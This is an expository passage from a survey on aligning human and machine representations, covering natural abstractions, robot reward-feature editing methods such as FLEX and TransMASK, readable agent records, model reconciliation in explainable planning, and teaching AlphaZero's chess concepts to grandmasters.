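Another reader thought the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which may depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Concepts like justice matter more for alignment because people's values involve many of them. A machine could learn every natural abstraction in physics and biology without learning the concepts that people most want it to respect.

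Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect every mind to use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have concepts that are almost but not quite the same. He argues that this is why people can learn a word from a few examples.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would therefore be many pairs of systems that predict the same things equally well using concepts that only partly overlap. Researchers would need to look for these pairs among systems trained without human language. A model trained on captioned photographs may learn English concepts just because they help it predict the captions, so a match with people wouldn't show that a system would learn those concepts from the world alone. The evidence that vision and language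 models converge is disputed for other reasons too.

The theory also needs more examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that writers on natural latents have worked through too few concepts precisely and have only loosely connected the mathematics to those concepts. The field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers, according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

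### Is alignment mainly a problem of translation?

*Alignment as Translation* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that as computing power and data become cheaper, software could in principle predict the physical world in microscopic detail, but people would still have to tell it what they want. They want things like trees and cats, not arrangements of molecules. An AI could translate between the two, but it would first need to understand that translation is its task. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers who don't realise they are supposed to be learning a language. Examples can't help until someone gets that first instruction right.

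One commenter questioned whether an AI would model the world at such a low level, since people use models at many levels at once. Wentworth agreed that real systems will often use many levels too, but saw no reason to expect those levels to match people's unless the structure of the world leads both people and AIs to the same ones.

Another commenter argued that designers could avoid about 95% of the problems by making AI systems act slowly and reversibly. People could stop a bad plan, correct the system and use it to help build a better system. Wentworth doubted that this would remove much of the danger, because the remaining errors might be rare enough to escape testing and still be catastrophic. People might also fail to understand a plan in time to stop it, and "reversible" is itself a human concept that needs translating. He thought checking everything would make a system too slow to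 compete, while the commenter thought the loss of speed was acceptable.

Language models have since made the first instruction look less difficult, because they learn human words from human text and usually understand everyday requests. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* (2022) distinguishes translating goals into a model cruder than a person's from translating them into a more sophisticated one. It predicts that ordinary AI progress will mostly solve translation into cruder models, and that translation into more sophisticated ones is harder. Success with everyday requests is therefore only weak evidence about systems that develop concepts people lack. Christiano and colleagues also warned that as language models become harder to understand, it may become unclear whether they use words to express what they represent or to predict what a person would say.

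### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Whether independently trained systems form matching concepts is an empirical question, and so is whether a reporter trained on easy cases answers honestly about hidden ones. Researchers could test the second by choosing a fact they know the model represents and hiding it from the reporter's evaluators. The dispute over slow and reversible systems is also partly empirical, because it depends on how many serious errors testing misses and whether people notice them in time.

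Experiments can't determine which measure of the symptoms should count as depression, or what people should value once they stop believing in ghosts. A complete description of both models would show every possible correspondence, but not which one the person's values refer to. Demski answers that the right correspondence depends on how people themselves think their concepts should change. An AI would have to learn those views too, and they may differ from person to person.

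Christiano and colleagues hope to postpone most such questions. They want a reporter to answer only mundane questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room or a person is alive. People could use the answers to stay safe and keep their options open, and leave harder judgements to future people with more time to think. This would make the problem much smaller, but people would still need to decide what counts as safe, and safety may have several counterparts in a machine's model, as depression does.

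## Can an agent learn a person's representation of a task?

A robot that carries mugs needs to know the few features that matter to its owner at a particular desk, not a theory of what people value. The owner can help it find those features, and how much help it needs depends on the kind of representation it starts with.

### Four kinds of robot representation

Bobu and colleagues reviewed over 100 robotics papers and compared raw observations, feature sets, embeddings and graphs. The table separates embeddings trained with human guidance from those trained without it, because the guidance makes a large difference.

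| Representation | What it captures | Irrelevant detail it lets in | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Everything the sensors record | All of it, including lighting and table texture | Often thousands of demonstrations per task |
| Feature set | Only the features on the list | Little, unless the list is too long | Someone has to think of every feature or teach it |
| Embedding, no human guidance | Whatever helps with a practice task, such as reconstructing the image | Anything else the practice task needs | Little for users, but designers must choose a good practice task |
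| Embedding, human guidance | More of what people care about | Less, given enough guidance | Labels or other answers from users |
| Graph | Only the listed entities and relations | Little | Building and maintaining the graph, or collecting a large dataset |

Raw observations leave nothing out, but a robot that learns from them can't easily tell a cause from a coincidence. If the laptop was on the desk only in demonstrations from sunny afternoons, a network could learn to take the detour whenever the sun shines. An embedding may have the same problem, since a network that has to reconstruct the whole image must encode the sunlight as well as the laptop. Human guidance can help, for example through AligNet or training on gaze.

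Feature sets and graphs exclude irrelevant details such as sunlight, and people can read them. But the robot will misread guidance about anything the designers forgot to include. Graphs are especially laborious to build because any pair of entities might need a relation, and there are 45 pairs among ten entities and 4,950 among a hundred.

The few studies that measured alignment suggest that only the right structure improves it. In one, embeddings trained with human guidance were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but lost this advantage when the robot had learned them imprecisely. Embeddings trained without guidance did better than raw observations if they separated the relevant factors cleanly, and significantly worse if they didn't. None of these studies tested graphs.

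### Editing features with words

Since people rarely list every feature in advance, a robot could start with a poor list and let them correct it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) introduced a method for this called FLEX. The robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features. FLEX uses a person's comments to choose the features and demonstrations to set the weights, because many explanations can fit one demonstrated path, while people's comments often name what matters and hint at why.

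In one experiment, a robot crosses a kitchen that contains a stove, a kettle and a fridge. It represents only two features, its distance to the goal and to the fridge. The person wants it to avoid hot things, doesn't care about the fridge, and says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A language model then edits the features in three steps.

- *Add.* The model judges whether the existing features can explain the comment. They can't, so it proposes the distance to the stove and writes code to compute it.
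- *Generalise.* The model puts the purpose of the comment into words, such as avoiding burns, and checks whether this purpose applies more widely than any of the features. It replaces the distance to the stove with the distance to heat sources, which include the kettle.
- *Mask.* The model considers each feature separately and removes those the task doesn't need. Here it removes the distance to the fridge.

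The robot now represents its distance to the goal and to heat sources, and learns from demonstrations how to trade them off. The model should evaluate relevance only after the features are final, because a new feature may still be too narrow.

Generalising depends on a text description of each object. The stove and the kettle share the property "heat source", but the stove, the kettle and the fridge all share the property "appliance". If the model had chosen "appliance" instead, the robot would have started to avoid the fridge as well.

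The researchers tested seven combinations of edits in the kitchen and in a similar world with lava and a swamp. They scored the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. The table shows four of the combinations.

| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only masks a long list of features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
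| Asks the model for a new list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so the methods that can make only one kind of edit were bound to do poorly. The method that prompts the model for a new list is a fairer comparison because it can make any edit. Both it and FLEX used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a current model might need less help from the three steps.

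In 105 separate trials of each step, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one comment in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. The high scores suggest that many such errors do little harm.

### A sequence of corrections

A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that carried a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Each task had five stages with different objects on the table, and the robot kept its edited features from one stage to the next. The coffee sequence shows that a mismatch can stay hidden.

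1. Only a bowl is on the table. The user wrongly thinks it matters and says, "Go near the bowl." The robot adds the feature.
2. A laptop appears, and the user tells the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl is now next to the laptop and draws the cup towards it, so the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone lies beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied. But it may represent only the laptop and miss the phone by luck.
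5. The laptop is gone, and a robot that represents only laptops carries the coffee over the phone. The user has to correct it again.

The user in stage 4 cannot tell from the robot's path that anything is wrong, just as with the robot that always keeps to the left edge of the desk. FLEX reached the user's true reward function after one or two corrections and performed well at all five stages, which suggests that it usually generalised from laptops to electronics before the phone appeared. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

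Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX and the two methods limited to one kind of edit. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unwanted changes (p = 0.047) than the method that only adds features. FLEX's advantage over the method that only masks was significant for understanding intent (p = 0.031) but not for avoiding unwanted changes (p = 0.074). FLEX was not significantly easier to use than either method.

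The participants taught the robot preferences that the researchers had chosen in advance, not their own. They saw the ideal movement next to the robot's, which made mistakes much easier to spot than they would be at home. They watched a simulation instead of a real arm because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward function by the end of the sequence.

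FLEX can't use a comment about how much something matters. "Stay even further away from the laptop" should change a weight, but FLEX looks only for features in it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, addressed this by combining what a person says with a physical push. Under their assumptions, the best estimate for each feature is

change in weight = (change in the feature + μ/v) / (1/w + 1/v)

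Here the change in the feature is the one the push caused, μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the words, and v is the uncertainty of that inference. The value of w, which is small for features the words don't concern, sets how freely the weight can move.

The owner's sideways push also lifted the mug by 3 cm. If the owner says nothing, w is 0.1 and the weight on height changes by 0.3, as before. If the owner also says "keep away from the laptop", w for height might fall to 0.001, and the weight would change by only 0.003. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this approach reduced the error in the learned rewards by more than 70% compared with pushes alone or simpler ways of adding language. But the list of features is fixed, so the words can't help if the distance to the laptop isn't on it.

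### Learning what to ignore

People can't always say what they attend to. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, March 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need their comments. As the robot learns to copy a person's demonstrations, it also learns which parts of its input to ignore.

The input s is a list of numbers, including the position of the gripper and of a box around each object. The robot multiplies it by a table of weights M, the *mask*, and chooses its action from the result. Training adjusts the mask and the robot's policy π together to minimise

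Σ ½‖π(Ms) − a‖²

where a is the action the person took. The weights in each row of M add up to 1, so the robot can give more weight to one number only by taking it from another.

Suppose the task is to pick up a green block, and a row of the mask starts with a weight of 0.5 on the green block's position and 0.5 on a red block's. Moving the red block by 10 cm then shifts the result by 5 cm, although the person's action stays the same. This makes the person's actions harder to predict, so training moves weight to the green block. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the same move shifts the result by only 0.2 cm.

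The researchers used 100 to 150 demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks and 20 to 25 for each of three tasks on a real arm. They then changed the scene, for example by covering the real table with a white sheet. TransMASK did better than the four other methods in nearly every comparison, even though two of those methods were trained on both scenes. The learned masks kept the robot and the target object and suppressed the table and background.

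The size of the advantage in changed scenes is less clear. Parekh and colleagues report it as about 9% over the next best method in one place and at least 30% over the other methods in another. These figures could agree if 9% means percentage points and 30% is relative to a success rate of around 30%. In the simulated tasks, every method's success fell by at least 45% when the table and lighting changed. TransMASK's success probably fell because its input also included features from a general image network, which don't separate objects from lighting. The mask suppressed most of these features, but not completely.

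### What the two methods cost and how they fail

FLEX needs demonstrations to set the weights, and its users also have to notice when something goes wrong and describe the mistake in a sentence. TransMASK needs only demonstrations, so its users don't have to know what they attend to, but someone has to guide the robot through the task 20 times or more.

TransMASK can fail when the demonstrations don't vary enough. If the laptop stayed at the far end of the desk in all 20 demonstrations, the person's movements would never depend on it, so the robot could learn to ignore it. Irrelevant objects can also correlate with the person's actions by chance, which Parekh and colleagues consider most likely in small datasets. The mask is also the same in every situation, so it is less suited to a lamp that matters only once it has fallen over than to things that always or never matter.

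A FLEX user can add the missing laptop to the robot's representation with one sentence, but only if they see the robot heading for it. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely held preferences but fails for unusual ones. Most people who protect a laptop would also protect a phone, but someone with a waterproof phone might not, and FLEX could make their robot take pointless detours.

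### Records that a person can read

After FLEX has edited a robot's features, a person can read the list and see that it contains laptops but not phones. Software agents can keep readable records as well. An agent built on a language model usually carries forward everything it has seen and done, as an ever longer text. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced this text in November 2026 with a short record that a program updates after every step:

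new record = φ(old record, latest observation, last action)

Researchers often call such a record the agent's "state", though it is a representation rather than the actual state of the environment.

In a text game where the agent has to find an object and put it somewhere, the record contains the agent's location, the places it has searched, the object's location, what the agent is holding and the current phase of the task. When the game shows what is in a cabinet, the program marks the cabinet as searched. If the object is there, the program records its location and changes the phase from searching to picking up.

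A language model proposed and revised these programs. The search for a good program favoured short records, but the agent had to keep at least 90% of its success rate with the full text. For this task, the average input fell from 281 to 82 tokens (short pieces of text), and success fell from 100% to 96%. Across ten kinds of task, the agent succeeded about as often with the records as with the full text. The average difference was 1.7 percentage points in favour of the records (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3).

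A user can check whether the agent has wrongly recorded that it searched a cabinet or that it is still holding a mug it dropped. They can also read the program to see what it will discard. The agent does depend on the record, since hiding any one of seven of the eight groups of variables significantly lowered its success rate, by up to 36.1 percentage points. But the user can't see how the language model weighs the variables when it chooses an action.

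Some of the records are also harder to read than others. For two kinds of task, moving two objects and an experiment with forces, the search found little better than a copy of recent events. Chittepu and colleagues also selected the programs for success at the task, not for a match with what people care about. If breaking a vase doesn't affect success, this selection doesn't favor programs that record a vase near the edge of the table.

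*Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) proposes that robots keep a readable model of the world that people can help maintain. The model would record how the robot has interpreted the situation and the person's intentions. If someone says "put that over there", for example, it might record "that" as the mug and "there" as the shelf, and the person could correct it before the robot moves. This position paper reports no new experiment. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be simple enough to update in real time but rich enough to capture how people interact, and that models written by hand have not scaled to the complexity of the real world.

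### Does a closer match help an agent learn values?

The most direct evidence comes from Wynn and colleagues, who gave agents fixed tables of how similar actions are. The full study, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, covers ten values and uses tables from 20 language models. The tables' correlation with people's similarity judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Twenty people rated 50 actions on each value from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. An agent received feedback on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

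The next table shows how the human-likeness of an agent's table correlated with its results for four of the values. A bad action is one rated below 50.

| Value | Average score while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
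| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For morality and integrity, agents with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions while learning. Most of these actions were rated just below 50, and the same agents took far fewer of the worst actions. For difficulty, a human-like table didn't help with new actions. The researchers suspect this is because people differ in which actions they find hard, so the average rating reflects no common view.

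The agents received only the language models' similarity tables, so a model's other strengths can't explain the results. Performance also rose as the researchers gradually moved each table towards people's judgements. But a human-like table isn't best for every task. When the score was the number of letters in an action's description, agents did better during learning with a table based on length than with the human table (80 against 70). Agents using the length-based table did much worse on morality, averaging 44 and taking 594 bad actions in 1,000 rounds, compared with an average of 80 and 38 bad actions with the human table.

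The effect was much weaker in agents that were language models. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, chose actions after reading a list of earlier actions and scores. Human-likeness correlated at only 0.10 with their average score and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. Developers had already trained these models on human preferences, and most took fewer than one immoral action on average, which left little room for improvement. A human-like representation therefore seems most useful to an agent that has to learn someone's values from scratch. Measuring how much it helps current models would require a harder test.

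### Why a poor match can also work

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths explain with a simple game why both very high and very low alignment might help. A teacher sees a new object and answers questions such as "Is it closer to the cup or to the plate?" The student has to work out where the object belongs in its own representation. Suppose a fraction ε of the teacher's answers are wrong by the student's standards. The useful information in each answer is then

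C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the student needs at least 1/C times as many answers as one that agrees with the teacher perfectly. That is 1.9 times as many if they disagree on 10% of answers and 8.4 times as many if they disagree on 30%. At 50% the answers are worthless. But at 90% the figure is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them all.

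The researchers compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements and found a similar U-shape. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, the five models closest to people by one measure were right 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the five in the middle and 31% for the five furthest away. A model's distance from the middle explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

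The experiment doesn't quite test the theory. The theory predicts a low point where student and teacher agree half the time, but the experiment measured distance from the average model. The two measures match only if the average model agrees with people about half the time. The good results at low alignment may also be largely due to particular model designs. For example, all the BEiT models were poorly aligned with people and learned well from few examples.

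Later results support the side of the U where more alignment helps. Making models more human-like with AligNet usually helped them learn from single examples. In simulations by Wynn and colleagues, agents did worse as the researchers randomised more of their similarity tables, and eventually did worse than an agent that ignored similarity. Neither study tested the other side of the U, where representations are systematically reversed. An agent on the desk couldn't rely on that side anyway, because it would have to know its judgements were reversed before it could correct them.

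### When the person's representation is the wrong one to copy

Suppose the robot's owner hasn't noticed a cable across the mug's path. Tracking the distance to the cable doesn't help the robot recover anything in φ_H, so the extra dimension only lowers the robot's score by λ on Bobu and colleagues' measure ψ. The measure works as intended only when the person represents everything that matters to them.

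FLEX can copy a mistake directly, as it did with the bowl. The person corrected that mistake two stages later because its effect was visible. A person who never knew a feature was important is less likely to restore it after masking has removed it. Designers could reduce this risk by applying the person's edits only to the reward function and leaving hazard detection unchanged. The robot could then ignore the fridge when choosing a route but still stop if the fridge door swung open.

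People's representations are also a poor guide in fields where people do badly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths think that in protein folding and drug design, for example, a model should instead match the laws that govern the system.

When people differ, an agent that learns from many of them may match none of them. If ten people rate an action at 90 and ten rate it at 10, the average is 50, which none of them would give. The similarity judgements in the 2023 study were group averages too, and Wynn and colleagues' value ratings all came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. Learning from one person avoids averaging but provides much less data. FLEX, for example, gets a few sentences from its user and fills the gaps with a language model's estimate of what most people want, so a user who says less will be treated more like an average person.

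## Can an agent change how a person sees the situation?

If the robot's owner hasn't noticed a cable across the mug's path, the robot should tell them. It has to work out what to say and when, and the owner may end up with a more accurate picture of the situation or may just agree with the robot more readily.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) studies robots whose plans are good but look bad to people. The robot plans with a model, M^R, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The person judges the plan by a different model, M^H. Earlier planning systems explained their plans only in terms of M^R, which helps an engineer who knows the robot's workings but may make no sense to anyone else. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed that the robot instead explain the differences between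 the two models that make its plan look wrong, which they called *model reconciliation*.

### A rescue robot takes the long way round

In an invented example, a robot in a damaged building has to reach an injured person. A commander outside follows the robot on a map made before the disaster.

| Route | Commander's map (M^H) | Robot's model (M^R) |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 minutes | Rubble in the way |
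| Stairwell | 6 minutes | Rubble in the way |
| Loading bay | Solid wall in the way | Gap in the wall, but no floor behind it |
| Basement | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

The robot also knows that a storeroom door has jammed, which affects none of the routes. It sets off through the basement, and the commander wonders why it is wasting five minutes.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

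C(π, M^R) = C\*(M^R) but C(π, M^H) > C\*(M^H)

Here the basement route costs 9 in both models. No route costs less in the robot's model, but the commander's map has one that costs 4.

An explanation is a set of changes to M^H, each of which makes part of it match M^R. The explanation is *complete* if the robot's plan is the best one in the changed model. A *minimal complete explanation* is one with the fewest changes. Mentioning the rubble in the corridor isn't enough, because the stairwell still seems to take only 6 minutes. Mentioning the rubble in both places is enough, so the robot needs to report only two of the five differences.

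Later information can invalidate a minimal explanation. If the commander later hears about the gap in the wall, the loading bay will look like a 7-minute route and the robot's choice will seem wrong again. The robot can prevent this by mentioning the missing floor at the start. The smallest explanation that no later correction to M^H can invalidate is called *minimally monotonic*, and in this example it has three changes.

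The differences can also concern actions. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it drives. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to anyone who doesn't know that the robot might otherwise topple.

### Do people follow such explanations?

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018), the same group, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, tested the idea on people with maps like the commander's. In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and had to justify its routes by correcting a teammate's map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly told the teammate every difference between the maps. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal complete explanations. Some also compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives, a comparison the theory leaves to the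 listener.

In another experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. On some maps, the explanation was too limited to show that the route was the best. Participants usually recognised this, so they weren't just accepting whatever the robot proposed.

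They also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model without help, but these requests suggest that they can't always do so, or aren't confident that they have.

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but in the experiment this meant using plans with a higher cost. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 changes to the map. Plans that matched the participant's map needed no changes but had a cost of 16, although the maps weren't all the same.

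The smallest explanation isn't always the best for the listener. Several may be equally small, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some of them more than others. Timing also matters. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues split explanations into parts and gave each part when the plan reached the relevant step. People in a simulated rover task found this less demanding and preferred it to hearing everything at once.

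*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether the plan has to be the best possible one. For systems that combine continuous and discrete changes, no general procedure can find the best plan, so a robot may only be able to show that its plan works.

### What if the robot doesn't know the person's model?

The original method assumes that the robot has a copy of M^H, but a real commander doesn't give the robot a list of their beliefs. In *On Model Reconciliation*, Ho and Tran (2022) let the robot learn about the person's model through dialogue. The robot proposes a plan with an explanation, and the person can accept it, point out that part of the explanation doesn't apply to their model, say which step wouldn't work, or offer a better plan. If the commander replies that the corridor takes 4 minutes, the robot learns that the rubble is missing from their map. Ho and Tran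 implemented both the robot and the person as programs and assumed that both are truthful and understand each other perfectly.

They also assumed that both sides describe the world in the same terms. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a way to relax this assumption. The person gives the system a list of concepts they use, and the system tries to explain itself with those. If it can't, it shows the person one situation where an action fails and others where it succeeds, and asks what is missing from the first. This works if the person knows the relevant concept but forgot to list it. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no sufficiently general method for people who lack the concept altogether.

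The riskiest assumption is that the robot is right. If it mistakes a shadow for rubble, it can still give a complete explanation, and the commander will accept the route and end up with a worse map than before.

### Letting the person correct the robot

Recent work allows corrections in both directions. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, developed a method for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which the user and the robot control together. The user might ask, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model matches the user's words to the robot's own names for things, such as "green_mug", and then checks the robot's records for one of these reasons:

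- The robot doesn't know this kind of object.
- It knows the object but doesn't detect one at the moment.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but a condition isn't met, such as the microwave being open.

The check may also find that the robot can do what the user wants after all. The robot reports its finding, which the user can accept or contradict. If the user says, "But the microwave is open!", the robot changes its record. If the robot can't detect an object, an image-processing model searches the camera picture for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user guides the arm to the object, and the robot adds the object to its model of the environment.

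Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 episodes, each with a picture, a matching robot model and a user's question. They ran each episode three times. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers, and the table gives the average of their grades.

| Task | Episodes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot doesn't detect an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition isn't met | 11 | 78.8% |
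| Suggest how to recover an undetected object | 16 | 78.1% |

Some of the errors came from mismatched symbols. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised the score for unmet conditions to 92.4%. The language model did considerably worse when it had only the picture.

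The same language model produced and graded the answers, but its grades agreed closely with the researcher's. A larger limitation is that the researchers played the user in the trials on the real robot. The results show that the robot can describe its own model accurately, but not that users understand the descriptions or recover from failures more easily.

Users can be wrong too. When someone guides the arm to a mug, the robot at least learns that the arm can reach that place, but if they tell it that the microwave is open, it accepts the claim without checking. The robot would catch some of these mistakes if it looked again before changing its record.

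### When should an agent speak up?

In these studies the person asks for an explanation, but people with false beliefs usually don't know that they need one. But a robot that corrected every false belief would be exhausting to live with. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) propose that the robot should step in only when a false belief or an unstated need blocks what the person is doing. In their example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot waits until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then brings it to him from the fridge.

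The researchers tested this in simulated homes with simulated people. Their own system, MindClaw, keeps one list of where things are and another of where each person believes those things are. When the lists differ, MindClaw checks whether the difference is hindering the person before it acts.

| System | Stepped in at the right time | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
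| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The high scores for silence are misleading, because OneThinker never acted in any episode. Its two timing scores still average 50%, which a system can achieve without understanding anyone. MindClaw did much better, but it missed almost two thirds of the occasions when someone needed help. Without its list of people's beliefs, it completed no tasks. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested, so the general-purpose models' scores may be out of date.

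Waiting to correct a false belief until it blocks the task makes sense for a lost apple but not for a hazard. Someone who wrongly believes the stove is off can carry on with the task until they touch it and get burned. A better rule would weigh the likely harm against the disruption of interrupting. Under that rule, the agent would speak up about a 5% chance of a burn but not about a 5% chance of opening the wrong cupboard.

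The robot can bring David the apple without correcting his belief about where it was. He may work out that it was in the fridge, or he may learn only that the robot finds things. The benchmark checks whether he gets the apple, not what he believes afterwards.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

David already knows what a fridge is. It is harder to tell someone about a thing they have no concept of. The best evidence that this is possible comes from chess. AlphaZero learned chess without human knowledge of the game and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new ideas from the program and teach them to some of the world's best players.

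They treated a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's internal representation. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the representations of the positions in the chosen line and a worse one. If one number in the representation is always higher along the chosen line, for example, v can pick out just that number.

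Most of the directions they found were useless or familiar, so they filtered them twice. They first kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which they could reconstruct from positions in human games at least as well as from positions in AlphaZero's games.

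Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the remaining concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
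| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of the opponent's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still gain an advantage. The grandmaster who studied the concept this puzzle illustrates solved none of four puzzles on it before seeing the solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

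Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers checked for this kind of general improvement in the earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, from which it learned much less. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters.

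An answer counted as "correct" if it matched the move AlphaZero chose. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where the program is known to be stronger than human players and anyone can check a move by continuing the game. In medicine or policy, agreeing with a machine would be much weaker evidence that a person had learned something true.

Capable systems may have many concepts that people lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers might still contain the same concepts in a less detectable form.

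### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples of concepts that were never named. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines will need new words for the concepts they don't share. In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added such words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained only the new word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data paired requests like "Give me a ___ answer" with answers of the intended kind, such as very short or flattering ones.

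On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The model could also describe what a new word meant, although it had not been trained on descriptions. To check these descriptions, the researchers put each one into the request in place of the word, which closed 83% of the gap.

But a description that works on the model may not inform a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16 and also worked on a Gemini model, but no English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". Gemma described another word, which meant wrong answers, as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, and never mentioned that they were false. Someone who relied on that description might trust a fluent wrong answer.

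The study didn't test whether people understood its words, and most of those words stood for ideas people already have. A test would have people read a word's description and then pick out the answers the word had produced.

### Persuading or informing?

An explanation persuades if the person agrees more afterwards, and informs if their picture of the situation becomes more accurate. It can do one without the other, even when everyone is honest. In one of Ho and Tran's examples, a robot has to put block b on block a, but a is on top of b. The person thinks the robot can do this in one move. The robot explains that it has to be holding b first, and that it can't pick b up while something is on it. The person then agrees that the job takes four moves, and the dialogue ends.

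But the person still has a false belief about how the robot takes one block off another. That belief makes no difference in this problem, so the robot can't detect it. In a later problem, the belief leads the person to propose an impossible plan.

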